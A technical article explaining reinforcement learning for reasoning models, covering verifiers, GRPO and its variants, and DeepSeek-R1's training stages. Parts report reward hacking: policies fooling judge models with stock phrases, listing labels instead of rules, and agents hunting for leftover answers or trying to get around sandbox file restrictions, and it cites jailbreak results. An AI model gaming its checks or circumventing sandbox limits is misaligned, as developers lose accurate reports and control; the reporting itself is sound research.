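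The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes well. A verifier that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the true answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides made more errors but caused only a plateau. The outcome depended more on how often the policy already produced the trigger and how much reward the trigger added. The errors were planted in a single arithmetic task, so the exact figures won't apply to other settings, but the results are a good reason to inspect high-scoring rollouts during training rather than rely on an error rate measured beforehand.

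### Reward hacking in practice

In DeepSeek's run with a learned helpfulness reward, the reward rose over about 700 training steps while pass@1 on Codeforces fell, within a range of roughly 28% to 36%. DeepSeek attributes the drop to systematic biases in the reward model. Response length may also have contributed, because DeepSeek trained the reward model on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens but did not limit the length of the responses that the model later scored. Some could have been longer than anything in its training data.

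Programmed checks don't rule out reward hacking either. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models must infer a general rule from examples, but the verifier checks only whether the rule labels those examples correctly. After reinforcement learning, one model responded to up to 74% of the hard tasks by listing the examples' labels instead of giving a general rule.

There are more opportunities for reward hacking when the policy is an agent, a model that does tasks by running commands and using other tools. Agents usually train inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe DeepSeek's experience running these sandboxes at large scale. Some agents searched the sandbox for answers left behind by the surrounding software, and others looked online for existing versions of the code they were supposed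 to write. An agent could then appear to pass a task without solving it as intended, and it wasn't possible to detect this reliably by checking only the final output. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on one of the models trained this way, says that attempts at reward hacking were frequent.

DeepSeek responded by removing leftover answers before training and restricting which files and network services an agent could reach. One agent tried to get around the file restrictions, and the attempt damaged the file system badly enough to shut it down. Huang and colleagues say the restrictions solve only part of the problem, but give no figures for how common the shortcuts were or how much the restrictions reduced them.

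### Tasks without a checkable answer

For some tasks, simple rules can't reliably determine whether the policy's answer matches the reference answer. The usual solution is to give a language model the question and both answers, and ask whether the answers agree. DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 this way to select some of R1's later SFT examples.

Aggarwal and colleagues compared three verifiers on two training sets. One set, DeepScaleR, consists of competition problems, mostly with short numerical answers. The other has about 249,000 graduate-level problems whose answers are mathematical objects, which can be hard to match by rule. For example, a rule-based checker treated −4ni and −4in as different answers. The table gives the average benchmark score of Qwen3-4B-Base after training. Its score before training was 13.3%.

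| Verifier | Trained on DeepScaleR (%) | Trained on mathematical objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Small judge fine-tuned for checking answers (1.5B) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier made little difference for numerical answers, but for mathematical objects only the large judge produced a big gain, and the small one left the policy worse than before training. Yet the small judge had agreed with human annotators on 83% of a set of disputed answers, which is further evidence that a fixed test can fail to show how a judge will perform in training. The large judge's advantage is harder to interpret because GPT-OSS-120B also wrote the problems and supplied the reference answers, so the 4B policy was learning partly from a much stronger model.

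Large judge models can be easy to fool. Gupta and Joshi report that responses that were only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. In a training run with a vulnerable judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". Adding more judges helps less than expected, since nine leading models made such similar mistakes that their combined verdict was only as informative as about two independent votes.

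For tasks such as giving advice or writing an essay, there may be no single reference answer. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model marks one by one. The criteria for medical advice might be that the response mentions a dangerous drug interaction and says when to seek urgent care. A rubric makes the judgement more specific, but the judge can be wrong about whether a response meets a criterion. The criteria can also leave out something important, and training then doesn't reward the policy for including it.

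Aggarwal and colleagues also tried judging without a written rubric. They trained a judge on problems with known answers, then used it to compare several of the policy's responses to the same prompt. This worked better than conventional reward models on instruction-following tasks. The judge did best when trained on responses from the policy it would later score. With that training, it outperformed the larger GPT-OSS-120B, which had not been trained this way. The result supports using judges for open-ended tasks, provided developers train them on the kind of response they will score.

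Majority-vote training uses no outside judge and takes the most common answer among the rollouts as the reference. *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this with training on true answers, starting from Qwen3-4B. The average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 64.5% to 71.1% with voting and to 71.7% with true answers.

But if five of eight rollouts agree on a wrong answer and only one is correct, majority voting gives each of the five an advantage of +0.375 and the correct one −0.625, so training makes the mistake more common. Voting also doesn't work for essays or plans.

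Rewards based on the model's own confidence can be computed for any text. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, tested an existing method of this kind, Intuitor, and one of their own. Their method favours responses that would change the model least if it trained on them. On Qwen2.5-3B, average mathematics accuracy rose from 48.3% to 57.1% with Intuitor, 59.1% with the new method and 59.2% with true answers. But the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 36.9% to 24.5% with Intuitor and to 32.7% with the new method, though it rose slightly with true answers. The new method also needs a correction for response length. Without it, responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed.

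The mathematics results are weaker evidence for these rewards than they appear. Wang and colleagues also tested a reward that ignores the final answer and scores only how the reasoning steps connect. Training with it reached 72.2%, slightly above training on true answers. Since such different rewards produce nearly the same score, the training is probably bringing out abilities the model already had. Some models improve even when the rewards are random. All these experiments used Qwen models on mathematics, where the starting model was often right. A model's confidence or majority answer is a much less reliable guide on problems it usually gets wrong.

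## The update rule, worked through with numbers

After the verifier scores the rollouts, GRPO uses the scores to update the policy. Most later methods follow the same procedure but change one or two terms in the formula.

### From rewards to advantages

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for one question and two of them are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Their standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around the mean, is

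$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.75^2+6\times 0.25^2}{8}}=0.433$$

GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$ and $R_i$ is its reward, while $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of all $G$ rollouts in the group. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the two correct rollouts together count as much as the six wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the scale of the rewards irrelevant. If the verifier scored wrong answers −1 instead of 0, the advantages would be the same.

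If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.

### The full formula

The advantages go into an objective, a quantity that training tries to increase. In Shao and colleagues' original version it is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\big(M_{i,t}-\beta D_{i,t}\big)\right]$$

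with the clipped term $M_{i,t}$ given by

$$M_{i,t}=\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where

- $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, the numbers that training changes;
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training questions and the groups of rollouts sampled for them;
- $o_i$ is rollout $i$, $L_i$ is its length in tokens, and $t$ counts through those tokens;
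- $r_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio for token $t$, explained below;
- clip replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit, and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2;
- $D_{i,t}$ measures drift from a reference model, and $\beta$ sets how much that drift costs.

The ratio compares the current policy $\pi_\theta$ with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version that wrote the rollouts:

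$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}$$

Both probabilities are for the same token, given the question $q$ and the tokens before it. The two versions differ because developers usually make several updates from each batch of rollouts, which are slow to generate. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and made 16 updates from them. The ratio is exactly 1 at the first update and moves away from 1 afterwards. Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch, so the ratio stayed at 1 and nothing was clipped.

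### What clipping does

Clipping comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once the ratio has left the permitted range. The table shows this for a token that had a probability of 0.30 when the policy generated it, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2.

| Rollout | Probability now | Ratio | Ratio × advantage | Clipped ratio × advantage | Smaller of the two | Does the token still affect the update? |
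|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (+1.73) | 0.39 | 1.3 | 2.25 | 2.08 | 2.08 | No |
| Correct (+1.73) | 0.21 | 0.7 | 1.21 | 1.39 | 1.21 | Yes |
| Wrong (−0.58) | 0.21 | 0.7 | −0.40 | −0.46 | −0.46 | No |
| Wrong (−0.58) | 0.39 | 1.3 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.75 | Yes |

In the first row, the formula uses 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08 however high the probability goes. Raising it further wouldn't increase the objective, so the token contributes nothing to the update. In the second row, the token belongs to a correct rollout but has become less likely. Taking the smaller value keeps the unclipped term, so the update can still raise the token's probability. The last two rows work the same way with the signs reversed.

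Clipping isn't a hard barrier, since changes made for other tokens can still carry a ratio past the limit.

### The penalty for drifting

The last term compares the policy with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen earlier copy of the policy. If $x$ is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, the penalty before multiplying by $\beta$ is

$$D=x-\ln x-1$$

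This is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the policy gives it 0.4, $x$ is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.19. Shao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04, so this subtracts about 0.008, which is small compared with an advantage of 1.73. R1 used a smaller coefficient.

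Many later methods leave out the penalty term. Liu and colleagues explain that in RLHF it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the learned reward model is accurate. A program that compares answers doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes, so this reason for the penalty mostly disappears. Yu and colleagues add that a policy learning long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point. Without the penalty, developers also don't need to run a reference model.

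### How PPO differs

PPO uses the same clipped ratio, but it calculates each token's advantage from its value model's predictions of the final reward, using a formula called Generalized Advantage Estimation. Leaving out an optional discount for later rewards, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=R_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

$V_t$ is the prediction just before token $t$, and $R_t$ is the reward given at that token, which is zero until the end of the response. Each $\delta$ therefore measures how much the prediction changed. When $\lambda$ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out, and the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at token $t$. When $\lambda$ is lower, later changes count for less.

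DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, using a 16B mixture-of-experts model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that with PPO's $\lambda$ at 0.95, the default in most open-source code, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. With $\lambda$ at 1.0, it nearly matched GRPO. A possible reason is that at 0.95, the final reward reaches a token 100 places earlier with a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. In a response of thousands of tokens, the training signal for nearly all of them would therefore come from the value model's estimates rather than from the verifier.

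So the comparison favours GRPO on convenience, since GRPO has no $\lambda$ to tune and no value model to train and store, but it doesn't show that GRPO learns better than a well-tuned PPO. DeepSeek also notes that PPO subtracts the drift penalty from the reward at every token, so longer responses accumulate a larger total penalty, which may discourage long reasoning. GRPO instead puts the penalty directly in the objective.

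### Two biases in GRPO

Liu and colleagues found that both of GRPO's divisions distort training. The first is the division by response length, $1/L_i$. Suppose that one of the six wrong rollouts is 200 tokens long and another is 2,000. Both have an advantage of −0.58, but after the division each token gets −0.0029 in the short response and −0.00029 in the long one. The longer a wrong response is, the smaller the penalty on each of its tokens. Correct responses also get less reinforcement per token as they get longer, which favors the shorter ones.

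The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows groups of eight.

| Correct rollouts | Standard deviation | Reward minus mean (right / wrong) | GRPO advantage (right / wrong) | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 2.0 |
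| 7 | 0.331 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 3.0 |

Very hard and very easy questions get a larger multiplier than evenly split ones. The gap widens in larger groups. With one success in 64 rollouts, the multiplier is 8.1. Only the minority rollouts on these questions get larger advantages than rollouts on evenly split ones, although *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the questions as getting larger advantages. Averaged over a group of eight, the size of the advantage is 0.66 with one success and 1.00 with four. Without the division, the averages would be 0.22 and 0.50. Evenly split questions therefore still have the largest average advantage under GRPO, but the division narrows their lead.

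Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. The advantage becomes the reward minus the group's mean reward:

$$A_i=R_i-\mu$$

In the example, the advantage is +0.75 for each correct rollout and −0.25 for each wrong one. The software sums the terms for all tokens and divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, so a token in a long response counts as much as one in a short response. Apart from a constant factor, these advantages are the same as those of RLOO, an earlier method that compares each rollout with the average of the others.

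In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, responses grew longer under both rules as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's and its accuracy was about the same, so the correction mainly saves tokens.

Some of the growth in response length can therefore come from the formula, though people usually take it as a sign that the model has learned to think harder. This isn't limited to GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't call for it. It is less clear how much the bias affected R1-Zero. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* uses one probability ratio for each whole response and doesn't divide by length, and DeepSeek doesn't say whether its code worked the same way.

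The length bias affects some models more than others. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging within each response made training unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose responses to the same question varied widely in length. Training was stable on a similar-sized model that had already learned from R1's outputs and whose responses varied less in length.

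### DAPO's four changes

Yu and colleagues, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B and reached only 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model. Yu's group then raised its score to 50% by making four changes, which together they call DAPO.

The first is a higher upper clipping limit. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes it from the update. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens while likely ones become more dominant, which contributes to entropy collapse, the loss of variety among rollouts. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. They left the lower limit at 0.8 because lowering it could push the probabilities of unlikely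 tokens down to zero.

Dynamic sampling discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and samples new questions until groups with mixed results fill the batch. Without it, each batch would hold fewer useful questions as the model improved, and the updates would become noisier.

DAPO also changes the averaging over tokens by summing the terms for every token in the group and dividing by the group's total number of tokens. Each token in the 200-token and 2,000-token failures above now gets the same penalty. Like Dr. GRPO, DAPO removes this length bias within a group, but it still divides by the standard deviation.

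The last change concerns responses that reach the maximum length before they finish. Marking them wrong can punish sound reasoning. Yu and colleagues first tried leaving these responses out of the update, then added a penalty that grows linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at the limit of 20,480. A response of 18,432 tokens therefore has its reward reduced by 0.5.

They added the changes one at a time and measured AIME 2024 accuracy, averaged over 32 samples per problem:

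| Training method | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + leave out unfinished responses | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, eight points, but it was added on top of all the other changes and might not add as much by itself. Equal token weights added only one point, although Yu and colleagues say this change also made training more stable. DAPO passed the score of DeepSeek's run with half as many updates, but each update took more work because dynamic sampling generates extra rollouts. Yu and colleagues found that this didn't increase total training time much, since most of the time is spent waiting for the few longest responses.

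### GSPO: one ratio for the whole response

The probability ratio can also cause problems in a mixture-of-experts model, where a router chooses which parts of the network, called experts, process each token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that after a single update to one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response were different. This makes the ratios for individual tokens fluctuate for reasons that have little to do with learning. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team, had previously stored the original choice of experts and reused it when calculating the ratios, which took extra memory and communication.

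Their new method, GSPO, gives the whole response a single ratio:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/L_i}$$

The fraction is the product of all the token ratios, and without the exponent it would be unmanageable. If each of 2,000 tokens became 0.1% more likely, the whole response would become 7.4 times as likely. The exponent takes the 2,000th root, which brings the figure back to 1.001. Because this average stays so close to 1, the clipping range has to be very narrow, and Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 to 1.0004.

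If one token in a correct 2,000-token rollout doubles in probability, from 0.01 to 0.02, and the others don't change, GRPO drops that token and keeps the other 1,999. Under GSPO, the ratio for the whole response is 1.00035, which is within the clipping range, so GSPO keeps all 2,000 tokens. If two tokens had doubled, the ratio would be 1.0007, which is outside the range, and GSPO would drop the whole response.

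In the Qwen team's test, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but reached higher accuracy for the same compute. GSPO also trained the mixture-of-experts model without the stored expert choices that GRPO needed. Alibaba used GSPO for its Qwen3 models, and *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training search agents, still builds on it.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to fixing a theoretical flaw in GRPO. A probability ratio is meant to correct for the difference between two policies on average over many samples, but GRPO applies it to one sampled token at a time, which mostly adds noise. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this explanation by removing the ratio as a weight and using it only to decide which responses to clip. On the same Qwen model, the learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped. The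 benefit therefore seems to come from clipping whole responses, and the correction may be unnecessary.

### CISPO and SAPO: keeping the clipped tokens

GSPO can still discard a useful response because of a few unusual tokens, and GRPO discards the tokens themselves. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a model report from the Chinese company MiniMax, links the loss of these tokens to GRPO's failure to produce long reasoning in early runs. Words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", which often mark a change of direction, were rare in the base model's output. Their ratios rose sharply after the first update, and clipping then removed them from the rest of the 16 rounds of updates on each batch. They therefore missed most of their training, and DAPO's higher limit didn't help enough.

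MiniMax's method, CISPO, limits the weight of a token without removing it. For each token it uses

$$\text{sg}\big(\text{clip}(r_{i,t})\big)\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

Here, sg stands for "stop gradient", meaning the software treats the clipped ratio as a constant when it calculates how to change the parameters. The update acts on the logarithm of the token's probability, which is not clipped. With an illustrative upper limit of 1.28, the token that doubled in probability would get a weight of 1.28, whereas GRPO and DAPO would give it zero.

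The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes capping the weights as a trade-off that makes the update slightly inaccurate on average but less noisy, while every token still contributes. When MiniMax trained Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's mathematics problems, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many steps. MiniMax ran both methods itself and had designed CISPO to address a problem in its own model, so the saving may be smaller elsewhere.

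Alibaba later replaced the clipping limit with a gradual reduction. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, introduced SAPO, which multiplies each token's usual effect on the update by

$$\text{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2}(r_{i,t}-1)\right)$$

This factor is 1 when the ratio is 1 and shrinks smoothly on either side, at a rate controlled by $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 1, a token keeps 98% of its effect at a ratio of 1.3, 79% at a ratio of 2 and 42% at a ratio of 3. A token whose ratio is far from 1 therefore loses some of its own influence without reducing that of the other tokens in the response.

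SAPO uses a larger $\tau$ for tokens with negative advantages than for those with positive ones, because lowering one token's probability raises the probabilities of perhaps hundreds of thousands of others, most of them unsuitable. Gao and colleagues found that this difference in $\tau$ made early collapse much less likely. SAPO trained stably for longer than GRPO or GSPO and reached higher pass@1, though all three could eventually become unstable. Alibaba used SAPO to train the Qwen3-VL family of vision-language models.

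GSPO and SAPO adopt neither of Liu and colleagues' corrections, so they still divide by the standard deviation and give each token of a long response less weight. CISPO, like DAPO, corrects the length bias but still divides by the standard deviation. Major developers can evidently train strong models with one or both biases in place.

### What "GRPO" means now, and the credit problem it leaves

Researchers now use the name GRPO for versions that include some of these changes. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues at PayPal, 2026) used public code whose unmodified GRPO has equal token weights, clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.28, and no drift penalty. This is close to DAPO without dynamic sampling. When a paper reports beating "GRPO", the baseline may therefore be either the 2024 formula or this stronger version.

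GRPO and the variants described above still give every token in a response the same advantage. In a correct solution of 3,000 tokens, the word "Let" gets as much credit as the step that settles the problem. Shao and colleagues' original paper included a version that scores each reasoning step, but it needs a second model to do so. The PayPal team instead measured the gap between the probabilities of the policy's two leading candidates for each token, and gave more of the credit to tokens where the gap was small, meaning the choice was close. For three tokens with gaps of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20 in a rollout with a positive advantage, the method multiplies the advantage by 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71, which keeps the average multiplier at 1. In a rollout with a negative advantage, the tokens with the smallest gaps get the smallest share of the penalty.

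On a 2B model, this raised average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks from 29.4% to 36.0%, and it helped in all five runs, each with a different selection of training problems. But the average answer also grew from about 1,200 tokens to 3,300, and the gains were largest in the two runs where plain GRPO had produced the shortest answers. Some or all of the improvement may come from longer reasoning, and the team didn't run the length-matched comparison that would show how much.

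## The stages of the DeepSeek-R1 training run, and when to distil instead

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero had one long stage of reinforcement learning. R1 had four stages, alternating between SFT and reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek also wanted a model that could write, follow instructions and explain itself.

### R1-Zero: a single long run

Each of R1-Zero's training steps used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, 512 in total. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them at random into 16 batches, one per update. A weak drift penalty (coefficient 0.001) kept the policy near a reference model. DeepSeek replaced that reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, which let the policy move a long way over the run.

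The run lasted 10,400 steps and used about 5.3 million rollouts. It took 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 69 seconds per step. The length limit was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 afterwards.

In the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rises from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The first version, from January 2025, gave the final score as 71.0%. The revision also raises R1-Zero's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, from 73.3% to 75.8%, but leaves its scores on MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces unchanged. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, so its extra stages seemed to add almost nine points in the first version but add only two in the second, which is about half a problem on a 30-problem test.

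DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 39.2% on AIME. But it was far better than R1-Zero at following format instructions, scoring 86.1% on the IFEval benchmark against R1-Zero's 46.6%.

### R1, stage by stage

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. In the table, CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, and Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge model compares the model's responses with another model's. The Codeforces row gives a rating, and the other rows give percentages.

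| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after cold start | After first RL stage | After 800,000-example SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard problems | 17.1 | 23.2 | 30.4 | 33.2 | 34.4 |
| Codeforces | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
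| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

**Cold start.** DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's responses to several thousand prompts and kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more using these as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3 also translated reasoning that had switched to another language. Fine-tuning the base model on this data greatly improved its instruction-following, but the fine-tuned model scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME. DeepSeek attributes the gap to the small number of training examples.

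The **first reinforcement-learning stage** restored most of the lost mathematical ability. It also introduced a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the intended language, which DeepSeek added to the accuracy reward. A correct answer with 90% of its reasoning in the intended language therefore earned 1.9, while one with all of it in that language earned 2. In a separate test without this reward, a 7B model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With the reward, the mixing stayed under control, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

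DeepSeek set the clipping parameter ε to 10 in this stage, although 0.2 is common. Clipping limits the probability ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which here are −9 and 11. A ratio can't be negative, so the lower limit has no effect. If the software applies the ratio to each token, the upper limit affects only tokens in successful rollouts that have become more than 11 times as likely. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 can therefore rise to 0.11 before clipping removes it from the update, compared with 0.012 when ε is 0.2. A token that starts above about 0.09 can never reach the limit. DeepSeek found that a lower ε removed too many tokens from the update and hurt performance, while a higher one risked instability. DAPO's higher limit and MiniMax's CISPO also address the loss of rare tokens from the update.

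**SFT on 800,000 examples.** DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt from the model it had just trained and kept only the correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. It also removed responses with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning. This produced about 600,000 examples. Another 200,000, largely from DeepSeek-V3's training data, covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. The average example was 5,355 tokens long.

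DeepSeek then went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on this collection, without reusing the parameters from the first reinforcement-learning stage. R1 therefore gained from that stage only through the examples. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The AIME score rose from 74.0% to 78.1% despite the restart, and the Aider-Polyglot score rose by 19 points, a gain DeepSeek credits to the added software-engineering data.

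The **second reinforcement-learning stage**, the last in the run, took 1,700 steps on a mixture of reasoning and general prompts. DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, from 1 to 0.7 because higher values produced incoherent text. It used the learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 steps, since longer training against them risked reward hacking.

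AlpacaEval rose by 25 points in this stage, more than in any other. The gain isn't all evidence of better answers, because a model trained to score well with one learned judge may score well with another partly because of style. R1-Zero's low starting score is also a little unfair, since DeepSeek showed the judge only the text after the reasoning, which for R1-Zero was just the final answer. DeepSeek calls the stage's gains in code and mathematics marginal, which is true of AIME and LiveCodeBench, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, its largest increase in any stage.

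R1 never caught up with R1-Zero on CNMO or GPQA Diamond. One possible reason is that R1's training took 80 hours on the same 512 chips, well under half of R1-Zero's time. Another is the style of reasoning that the cold start imposed. DeepSeek concedes that imposing human preferences about style might limit the potential of R1-Zero's raw reasoning. None of its experiments tests the two explanations separately.

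DeepSeek also tested R1 on AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release. R1 solved 75% of the problems and OpenAI's o1 solved 80%, so leaked questions can't account for most of R1's mathematical ability. R1 did worse on safety. When DeepSeek used jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, the share of unsafe responses rose from 25.2% to 85.9% for R1 and from 17.6% to 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3. An external filter reduced R1's figure to 4.3%, but people who download the model don't get the filter.

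### What the $294,000 covers

DeepSeek reports 147,000 H800 GPU-hours for the whole project: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the SFT data and 41,000 for R1. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this comes to $294,000.

The total does not include the base model's pretraining, pilot experiments with a 30B model on older A100 chips, the failed runs on smaller models, or pay for annotators and researchers. It is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the final runs with the base model, code, data and settings already in hand, but developing the method cost more.

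### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

DeepSeek experimented with process reward models, which score each step of a solution and so could locate the policy's mistakes. Defining a step in general reasoning was hard, and deciding whether a step was correct was harder. Labels from models were unreliable, and people couldn't label enough steps. The policy also learned to exploit the reward model, which then needed retraining. DeepSeek still found such models useful for choosing the best of several finished responses, but the benefit in reinforcement learning didn't justify the extra compute.

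The other abandoned method was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go. It explores possible continuations as branches of a tree, guided by a value model that estimates which branches are promising. DeepSeek had the model divide its answers into marked steps, searched over those steps for correct solutions, and trained both models on the results. Text offers far more continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek limited the number of branches to keep the search manageable, but the search could then get stuck on poor solutions. It also needed an accurate value model, which is hard to train. That difficulty was one reason DeepSeek preferred GRPO to PPO.

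DeepSeek says these failures don't prove that either method can't work. It also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because the tests took a long time to run. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, only seven points more than DeepSeek-V3.

### Ring-2.5-1T-Zero: zero RL at a trillion parameters

In July 2026, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, described a similar run on a larger model. The researchers, from Ant Group and three Chinese universities, started from Ling-2.5-1T-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion and 37 billion. They used 320 H200 chips and trained in four stages:

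1. The first reinforcement-learning stage used 16 rollouts per question and CISPO's capped weights, with the cap at 5. It gave every token equal weight, which encouraged long responses. The length limit started at 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps until it reached 64,000.
2. For self-distillation, the researchers sampled several responses to each question from the trained model and kept the shortest correct one. The model then removed any parts of it that it judged redundant. They fine-tuned the original base model on the results for three epochs, or passes through the data.
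3. The second reinforcement-learning stage divided each response's contribution by its length, to stop responses from growing, and dropped the drift penalty.
4. The third reinforcement-learning stage sorted questions into three levels of difficulty, with limits of 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. Each level had its own system prompt, an instruction placed before the question, so users can choose how long the model reasons.

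The table gives pass@1 averaged over 64 runs. HMMT is a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT, and IMOAnswerBench consists of olympiad-style problems with short answers. For the rows marked "double window", the researchers let the model handle longer texts than it had seen in training.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First RL stage | 89.1 | 84.2 | 66.2 | 59.3 |
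| Self-distillation | 92.3 | 88.1 | 71.2 | 63.8 |
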